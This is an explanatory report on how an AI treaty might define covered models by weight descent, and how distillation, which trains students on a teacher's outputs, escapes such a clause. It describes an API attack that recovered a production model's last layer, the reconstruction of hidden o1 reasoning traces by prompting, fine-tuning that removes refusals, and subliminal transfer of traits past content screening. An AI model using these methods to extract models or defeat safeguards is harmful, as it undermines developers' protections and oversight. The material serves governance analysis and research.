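# Models trained on other models' outputs and treaty coverage defined by weight descent

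## Weights, copies and outputs: what the question is about

An international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence would have to define its covered models, the AI models that carry its obligations, such as safety testing or limits on release. One way is to list particular models and automatically include every model made by copying or altering a listed model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Such a rule is a weight-descent clause. But a developer can also build a new model by training it on an existing model's answers. This technique, distillation, passes on ability without copying weights, so the new model falls outside the clause.

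### Weights and the computation that sets them

The language models behind chatbots take in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and compute the probability that each token in their vocabulary comes next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The code for this is short, and developers publish versions of it freely. A capable model differs from a useless one mainly in its weights, billions of numbers by which the code multiplies its representation of the text, layer after layer, to compute the probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

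Training usually begins with random weights, and hence with gibberish. The training software feeds in a passage, has the code predict each next token, and computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability *p* that the code gave to the token that really came next: *L* = −log *p*. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the software moves all the weights a little that way:

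*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. Developers repeat the update over trillions of tokens of text, then continue training with example conversations and rewards for good answers. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody can yet determine most of a model's abilities by inspecting the finished weights, so developers test the model to find out what it can do.

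Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a model like Llama, each token takes about two operations per weight for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more for working out the updates, so the total is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Meta reported.

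Two models with equal training compute can differ widely in what they do, because better data and algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Legislators still use compute as a measure, partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with a little under two fifths of that number.

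### Five ways to get one model from another

How an outsider can build on a model depends on what its developer releases. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests and get text back without seeing the weights. Other companies publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

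Someone who holds a model's weights can copy the file. The copy contains the same numbers in the same order, and under the same settings it gives the same probabilities for any text.

Fine-tuning continues training finished weights on a smaller, chosen body of text, using the same update rule. If *W* stands for all the original weights, the result is *W* + Δ, where Δ is usually a small change to each number. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens, the length of about 750 long novels, would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one part in 156,000 of what Meta used to train it. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an API, keeping the altered weights on their own servers while the customer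 pays to use them.

Compression makes the file smaller. The commonest method rounds each weight to a coarser value, for instance from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks those 810 gigabytes to about 200 and often costs little ability. Another method deletes weights that contribute little. (Engineers sometimes call distillation into a smaller model "compression" too. Here the word means operations on the weights themselves.)

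Merging combines two or more models with the same internal layout, usually ones that share an ancestor, by averaging their corresponding weights. Merging two models gives the weights *α* · *W*₁ + (1 − *α*) · *W*₂, with *α* between 0 and 1, and the merged model has both as parents.

Training on outputs differs from all of these. A developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, stores the answers, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student may have a tenth as many weights as the teacher and a different layout, so that no weight in one corresponds to any weight in the other. The developer needs no access to the teacher beyond an API account.

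Every weight in a copied, fine-tuned, compressed or merged model is computed from the parent's weights, and someone with complete records could trace each number back. A student model's weights also depend on the teacher's, since different teacher weights would have produced different answers and so a different student, but this dependence runs through text. The developer can edit the text, translate it, mix it with human writing, or buy it from a broker who never mentions its source, and the training software processes an answer from the teacher exactly as it would the same answer from a human expert. The chain of calculation from the teacher's weights to the student's therefore breaks at the text. If the developer starts the student from a third party's open weights instead of random numbers, the student descends from the open-weight model but still not from the teacher.

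### Why a drafter would choose weight descent

Under a definition that fits these cases, model B descends by weights from model A if someone produced B's weights by copying or modifying the weights of A or of a model that already descends from A. The relation carries through any number of steps, so a compressed merge of two fine-tuned copies still descends from the original. Descent depends only on a model's history, though similarity between the two sets of weights may be evidence of that history. A model would still descend from the original after losing all the original's abilities, and after years of further training unless the drafters wrote in a limit.

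Defining coverage by weights appeals to treaty drafters partly because weights are a definite object, a file stored on machines in particular places. A standard mathematical function condenses the file into a string of 64 characters, its hash, and two parties who compute the same hash can be practically certain that they hold the same weights. Ability is much harder to measure, since a model's test score varies with how the testers phrase the questions and how long they keep trying. Because copies of the weights are identical, one round of testing covers all of them.

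Listing hashes alone would be useless, though, because changing the last digit of a single weight changes the whole hash while the model behaves as it did before. A threshold on training compute fails similarly if it counts only the latest developer's operations. The fine-tuning run above, at 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, falls short of California's threshold by a factor of about 400,000, although the resulting model has nearly everything that the full training gave it. Defining coverage by weight descent solves both problems because, as Schwab and colleagues argue in their case for regulating models as well as applications, training establishes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them.

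Models usually inherit the abilities of the models whose weights they descend from, but not always. Careless compression can ruin a model, and some fine-tuning removes abilities, so a weight-descent clause will cover some harmless models. Drafters could accept this, since they can exempt those models. Dangerous models that the clause leaves out are a worse problem.

Suppose a treaty covers a model called Alder and any model derived from its weights. One company obtains Alder's weights and fine-tunes them on chemistry papers to make Birch. A second company, which has only API access, sends Alder two million chemistry questions and uses the answers to train its own model, Cedar, starting from random weights. The treaty covers Birch but not Cedar, even though testers who give both models the same tests find no difference between them in useful or dangerous chemistry.

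Drafters who wrote the clause to control dangerous chemistry would want it to cover Cedar too. They could add an output-derivation clause, which also covers models trained on a covered model's outputs, or replace ancestry with a capability criterion, which covers a model for what it can do. An output-derivation clause would cover Cedar but not an equally capable model whose developer never used Alder, and an inspector would have to prove which model was trained on Alder's outputs. A capability criterion would make coverage depend entirely on tests. Cedar matches Alder by stipulation, but the size of the gap in the weight-descent clause depends on how often students match their teachers in practice, which is an empirical question.

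### International agreements in December 2026

No AI agreement among states has yet had to deal with a case like Birch and Cedar. The nearest thing to a general treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its second article defines an "artificial intelligence system" as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter meets that definition, and so would Alder, Birch and Cedar. The breadth suits a convention about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the definition does not help distinguish one model from another because it does not mention weights, compute or ancestry. China also took no part in negotiating the text. Schwab and colleagues find that none of the eleven states outside the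 Council's membership that negotiated it came from continental East Asia.

Domestic law goes a little further. The European Union's AI Act defines a model by its training on large amounts of data and its "significant generality", meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Birch and Cedar would probably both qualify if they kept general abilities alongside their chemistry, since the definition does not depend on where a model's weights came from. A treaty drafter would find few definitions to borrow elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.

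Almost all frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments would matter most. They began to talk in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for using the channel.

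The Shenzhen meeting produced the phrase "minimum guardrails" but no definition of a covered model. Trump used the phrase in an interview with NBC and added that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relays the interview at second hand, so the wording may be slightly off. The Chinese side offered nothing more precise. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology.

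A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more concrete commitment, saying both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By November 28, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Whatever its details, such a rule doesn't need a list of models, because it applies to the decision to strike. It would bind a general using Cedar as much as one using Alder.

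*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying before the summit that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing "advanced models" before release. They can exchange methods without agreeing on which models count as advanced, but an obligation to test would require such an agreement. Trump and Xi next have the chance to discuss it in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

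## What passes from teacher to student

Cedar's developer had only Alder's written answers. The researchers who developed distillation had much more to work with, because they owned their teacher models and could read every probability those models computed. They wanted a smaller model that cost less to run. Developers have since found ways to train a student using only text, or even only grades.

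### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for every option. A formula called the softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities *p* that add up to one:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

The sum runs over all the options, and *T* is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. For example, a model that sorts photographs might give a picture of a BMW the scores 4 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2, the formula first halves every score, giving probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the unlikely options get larger shares.

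Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used softened probabilities like these as training targets. The BMW, the truck and the carrot are their example. A teacher rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it does so far more readily than it mistakes one for a carrot, and those relative sizes show how the teacher generalises. In their procedure the teacher runs at a high temperature over a set of examples, the student trains at the same temperature to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, and the finished student goes back to temperature 1. If the developer also knows the right answers, the loss has two parts:

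*L* = −*T*² · Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ* − *λ* · log *q*(right answer)

*p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, both at temperature *T*. The last term is the ordinary training loss at temperature 1, with a weight *λ* that worked best when small. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections from the teacher's probabilities by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying by *T*² makes up for that.

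Softer targets give the student information about the wrong options, as a single training step shows. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Training lowers each score in proportion to the student's probability minus the target, so a negative difference raises the score. With the plain label "car", the targets are 1, 0 and 0, and the update raises "car" and lowers "garbage truck" and "carrot" equally. With the targets from temperature 2, the differences are −0.33 for "car", 0.09 for "garbage truck" and 0.24 for "carrot". The score for "carrot" therefore falls almost three times as far as the score for "garbage truck", which teaches the student that a garbage truck is more like the car in the photograph than a carrot is.

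Temperature matters most when the teacher is nearly certain. A model trained to classify handwritten digits might give one 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s, but they are too close to zero to affect the loss unless a higher temperature increases them.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at temperature 20. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train a student, and it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 test images of a 3. This rose to 98.6% after they adjusted one number, the student's overall bias toward answering "3", though they chose the adjustment using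 the test images, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. The student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

In a language model the options are tokens, and the student has a distribution to match at every position in the text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split the loss at each position into two parts:

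−Σ *p* log *q* = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

*H*(*p*), the entropy, measures the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change. *D*(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. For the untrained student above and the targets from temperature 2, the loss of 1.10 is the sum of an entropy of 0.83 and a divergence of 0.27. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a teacher's answer of 1,000 tokens supplies 100 million probabilities, compared with 1,000 tokens for the same answer as plain text.

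This method needs all or most of those probabilities, and its standard form also needs the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher can compute the probabilities. The developer then uses the teacher's weights in every step of the calculation, perhaps for weeks, but copies none of them into the student. A customer with only API access cannot use this method. Some APIs have returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from proprietary models, treats generated text as the only output a customer gets from models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

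### Learning from text alone

Kim and Rush worked out the text-only version for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every complete output *y* that could follow an input *x*:

*L* = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log *q*(*y* | *x*)

That sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of just 20 tokens. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) gives the usual shortcut, which keeps only the teacher's most probable output, *ŷ*, and reduces the loss to −log *q*(*ŷ* | *x*). This is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's text in place of a human translation. Cedar's developer trained Cedar on Alder's answers in this way.

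Chat services usually return a random draw from the teacher's distribution, so their answers carry some information about the probabilities. If a developer asked the teacher the BMW question a hundred times at temperature 1, about 87 answers would be "car", about 12 "garbage truck" and one or two "carrot". An option with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear. Text would therefore carry very little of the information that taught the digit student about 3s, unless the developer paid for an enormous number of answers.

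Training on a teacher's text also passes on much of its wording, and a student can match that wording more closely than the teacher's judgment. In Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a student trained directly on GPT-5-Chat's answers shared more of its exact word sequences than a student trained by a different method, but scored lower on answer quality. Measurements of how much ability passes to the student vary widely.

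Any paying customer can train on the text a model produces, whatever the terms of service say, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing so.

### Reasoning traces and records of work

Much of what a student learns depends on which text the teacher returns. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a student can train on this reasoning trace as well as on the answer. If the teacher's answer to 17 × 24 is just "408", the student has one result to imitate. If the trace reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", the student can imitate each step and apply the same steps to other multiplications. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the opposite case, in which a student answers an arithmetic problem with 21 and is told only that 21 is wrong. The student can't tell from that feedback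 whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake.

Several companies that sell API access hide the model's reasoning trace, but customers still see the explanation in the answer, which may be quite detailed. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), student models learned to reason from the visible solutions of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, without access to their hidden reasoning. Hiding traces makes a teacher less useful for distillation but doesn't prevent it.

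Another kind of record is the log of an agent's session. An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command such as a web search or a piece of code, reading the result and choosing the next command. The log holds the task, the commands and the results. To train on it, a developer computes the usual loss on the tokens the teacher wrote and supplies the rest as context. A customer who runs an agent through an API on their own computer already has most of the log, because the commands ran there, though the reasoning between commands may be missing.

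Imitating long sessions is harder than imitating answers, because each action changes what the student sees next. Song and Zheng cite an older result on imitation that, in the worst case, the loss from small errors grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a student departs from the teacher's behaviour once in a thousand steps, on a task of 100 steps. If each slip ruins only its own step, the expected loss is a tenth of a step. If each slip also ruins every later step, because the teacher's logs don't cover the situation the student is now in, the expected loss is about five steps. The remedy is to ask the teacher what to do in the situations the student gets into.

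### Grading the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text it trains on, and the teacher model judges that text. The name comes from "policy", the technical word for how a model chooses its next token or action. If the student takes a wrong turn halfway through a proof, the teacher's judgment provides guidance at that point, which a proof the teacher wrote from scratch might not.

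In the original form, the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its full next-token distribution at every position of that answer, and the update moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. Many developers use the reversed divergence, *D*(*q* ‖ *p*), which mostly penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, whereas *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) mostly penalises it for leaving out text the teacher might write. The difference matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. If the teacher's answers fall into two separate clusters and the student can only form one, *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) spreads the student's answers across both clusters and the space between them, while *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) tends to settle them on one cluster.

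Either way, the conventional loss needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, as *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes. Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the method usable by people who don't hold the teacher's weights, whom this requirement had seemed to exclude.

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research made up for the missing probabilities by training a second model, called a discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 chat prompts from the student's. The discriminator's score for each answer was the student's reward, and the discriminator kept training as the student improved. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. The method uses the teacher only once, to produce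 the stored answers. The rest of the training runs on the developer's own machines, where the company that runs the teacher cannot see it.

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher write the marking scheme. For each question, the teacher receives several of its own answers and the student's current attempts, then lists weighted criteria that identify what the attempts lack. It then checks each attempt against each criterion without being told which model wrote the attempt. An attempt's reward is the share of the total weight it earns.

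One of their questions is whether *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 can be divisible by 2024. It cannot, because the first three terms sum to *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), which is always even, so the expression is odd. The teacher wrote five criteria with a total weight of 22. An attempt that factorised correctly but never gave the general argument about odd and even numbers earned 17, or 0.77. An attempt that invented a derivation and guessed 337 earned 5, or 0.23, all of it for giving a definite final answer. When the researchers asked for a single overall grade instead, the two attempts got 0.70 and 0.55, which separated them much less clearly.

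Surprisingly, marking worked better than matching probabilities. When they gave the same student an open-weight teacher, so that both methods were possible, marking closed 74% of the gap in competition mathematics and matching probabilities closed 42%. They attribute this to the teacher's probabilities rewarding text that resembles its own. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at each problem in a set, the marking scheme scored the correct one higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities favoured it only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The evidence comes from one small student, the four-billion-weight Qwen3-4B, and a few mathematics contests, so it may not carry over to other subjects, but it does show that withholding probabilities is a weak defence.

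Marking works through an ordinary API, and Hong and colleagues also ran it with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. The teacher gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1, and only these scores pass from the teacher into the student's weights, so the student never imitates the teacher's sentences. Together, though, the scores carry a good deal of the teacher's judgment.

### Why the two sets of weights do not match

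In all of these methods, the loss is computed from the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so training does not pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues thought people had been slow to explore distillation because they identified a model's knowledge with its particular weights. They proposed thinking of that knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which many different sets of weights can carry out.

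A student can match its teacher's outputs without having the same weights. Suppose a teacher has two weights and multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so its output is always six times its input. A student with the same structure, trained on those outputs, can match them with any two weights whose product is 6. If both its weights start at 1, small training steps change them equally, and both end near 2.45. If they start at 0.5 and 3, they end near 1.75 and 3.44. All three models give the same output for every input, but their weights differ. The student's final weights depend on its starting values, and a student that began from the teacher's own starting values would end at 2 and 3.

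Large networks have far more freedom of this kind. The units within a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing any output. The larger of Hinton's digit networks had two layers of 1,200 units each, and the number of possible orderings of one such layer has 3,176 digits.

This is why a developer who starts from random weights can train a student that behaves much like its teacher, even though comparing their weights would reveal no connection. The two-weight example also suggests an exception when teacher and student start from the same weights.

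### Traits that pass between related models

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported the most striking example of that exception, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. After this training on numbers alone, the student names cats much more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model.

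In Cloud's experiments, the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not when their starting weights were independent. Cloud's explanation is that one set of weights computes everything a model writes, so the change that makes it favour cats also shifts, very slightly, which numbers it picks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a case in which raising a model's probability of "owl" also raised its probability of "087". A student that starts from the same weights and learns to reproduce the shifted numbers moves its weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's, and so acquires the preference too. In a student with unrelated weights, the same shift in numbers has no particular connection to cats.

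Later work has made the boundary less clear-cut. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students trained on lists from unmodified models. Most of their models were small Pythia models with 160 million weights. For one comparison, they paired these with OLMo, a family with a different design.

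| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

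The rise is in the probability that the student names the animal. Even the bottom rows are far above chance, so a shared starting point is not necessary. But the effect between unrelated models is tiny, and in Pythia the strongest cases came after enough training to damage the student's command of language. The original finding is still a fairly good rule of thumb when the student learns from text, but it fails when the student sees probabilities. Under on-policy distillation with the teacher's full distribution, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage.

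Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they fine-tuned all of a student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, and even then it usually faded if the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get the effect with full fine-tuning in their small Pythia models. Abilities can pass to a student the same way as harmless preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The student could already count letters a little, so the training may have strengthened an existing skill instead of supplying a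 new one.

A developer who screens a teacher's text for forbidden subjects can still pass on something the screening was meant to stop, especially when the student is closely related to the teacher. In the strongest case, both models' weights descend from the same base. A treaty that listed the base would cover both models, but one that listed only the teacher would not cover the student, even though the student's weights had moved in the same direction as the teacher's.

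### Weights recovered through an API

Subliminal learning passes traits without passing any weights, but some weights can be recovered from a model's outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used less than $20 of API access to recover the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. They also found the exact width of the larger GPT-3.5-turbo, meaning how many internal numbers it uses for each token, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission, confirmed the results with the company and deleted the data.

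The last layer is a small part of a model and does nothing useful alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Later work, such as *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), aims to estimate a model's width, depth and total number of weights through more restricted interfaces. These estimates would not reveal any of the weights themselves.

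Nobody has shown that a customer can rebuild a large commercial language model from its answers, so in practice distillation through an API still leaves the teacher's weights behind. But the 2024 result means that API access does not prove that no weights passed. A developer who built a recovered layer into a new model would have copied weights, even though they came through an API. The copy would not match the original number for number, because infinitely many versions of the layer fit the same answers, and Carlini and colleagues could recover it only up to an unknown mathematical transformation. Comparing hashes would therefore not reveal the copying, but an inspector with both layers could work out the transformation and line them up, which is how Carlini and colleagues checked their copy.

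## How much capability a student gains

Until late 2024, the published evidence suggested that a student trained on a stronger model's answers picked up its writing style and little else. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open-weight models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons on 255 new prompts, about 70 paid raters judged the best student's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's roughly 70% of the time.

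The students did much worse on factual questions. ChatGPT answered 31% of the Natural Questions test correctly. Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA answered 20% correctly before training on the conversations and 15% afterwards. The training had mostly changed the form of the answers. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, a student trained on 150 million tokens did the same 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. Raters without expert knowledge mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

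Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. Matching ChatGPT across the board from a weaker base would therefore take imitation data on roughly the scale of pretraining. Copying one skill was much easier. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on those raised the 13-billion-weight model's score from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. The difficulty of matching ChatGPT across the board should not reassure a drafter worried about Cedar, because Cedar's developer wants only the chemistry.

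### What reasoning traces changed

In 2023, ChatGPT answered immediately, so student models trained on its answers learned from conclusions with a little explanation. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, write long reasoning traces in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again, but OpenAI showed customers only a summary of these traces.

By November a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University had found a way round this. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) does not fully disclose the method, but according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the group prompted the smaller o1-mini to expand its summaries back into full reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on tens of thousands of the resulting traces. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational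 Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the student solved 13, OpenAI's o1-preview 12 and o1-mini 21. The paper's headline claim, that simple distillation beat o1-preview, therefore rests on a difference of one problem, and the student fell well short of its teacher, o1-mini. The comparison also omits the base model's score, so it doesn't show how many more problems the student solved because of the fine-tuning.

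Huang and colleagues also tested whether mathematical reasoning carries over to other subjects. They picked about 5,000 of the o1 outputs that contained reflection and self-correction, had a model translate them into Chinese, and fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the 10,750 examples in both languages. Its scores on two sets of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its scores on three tests of factual knowledge fell, slightly on two and from 69.1 to 62.7 on the third. Its score on one safety test fell from 92.0 to 86.5. This looks a lot like the 2023 pattern of better general answers with no added knowledge.

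Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this gain more cleanly in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed the questions that two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, then chose 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers made it keep working by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, compared with 18 for the teacher.

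A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and the researchers graded 46% of the answers as wrong. The student probably learned to work at length and check itself, using mathematics it already had from pretraining. Training on all 59,000 examples added little. Training on 1,000 picked at random gave a much worse model, so the choice of examples mattered.

*The Distillation Game*, a paper from May 2026, compares how much a student gains from traces and from answers alone. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, training on questions and answers alone brought the student to 3.4%, while training on the teachers' traces brought it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, which has harder contest problems, answers alone gave 11.3% and traces 12.1% to 16.3%. The untrained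 model scored about 1% on both tests, probably because it failed to give answers in the expected form, so some of the rise must come from learning that form. Even so, traces raised the score far more than answers alone did on the easy problems, but by at most 5 points more on the hard ones.

### Six students of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much larger experiment using its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model with 671 billion weights that learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, in which training software rewards the model's correct attempts at problems. A version of R1 from partway through this process wrote several solutions to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. With some general conversation and writing added, this made 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight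 models from Alibaba and Meta on this text, without using R1's probabilities or any reinforcement learning on the students.

| Model | Weights, in billions | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
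| Student from Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 32 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

All scores are percentages. The bottom row is the most informative because it shows how the same base model scored without distillation. DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and it scored 26 points lower than the distilled model on AIME and 7 points lower on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

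The 32-billion-weight student closed about 86% of the gap to R1 in contest mathematics (AIME) and 58% in science (GPQA). These estimates are rough because DeepSeek gives no scores for the student before it was trained on R1's traces. They use the scores of a close relative, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as the starting point, which Muennighoff and colleagues measured at 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA. The larger gain in mathematics fits the idea that traces teach a way of working better than they teach facts.

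The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, had especially uneven results. It scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics exam, against GPT-4o's 9.3%. On GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, it scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%, and it solved about half as many programming problems as GPT-4o. Its mathematics scores are therefore a poor guide to its overall ability.

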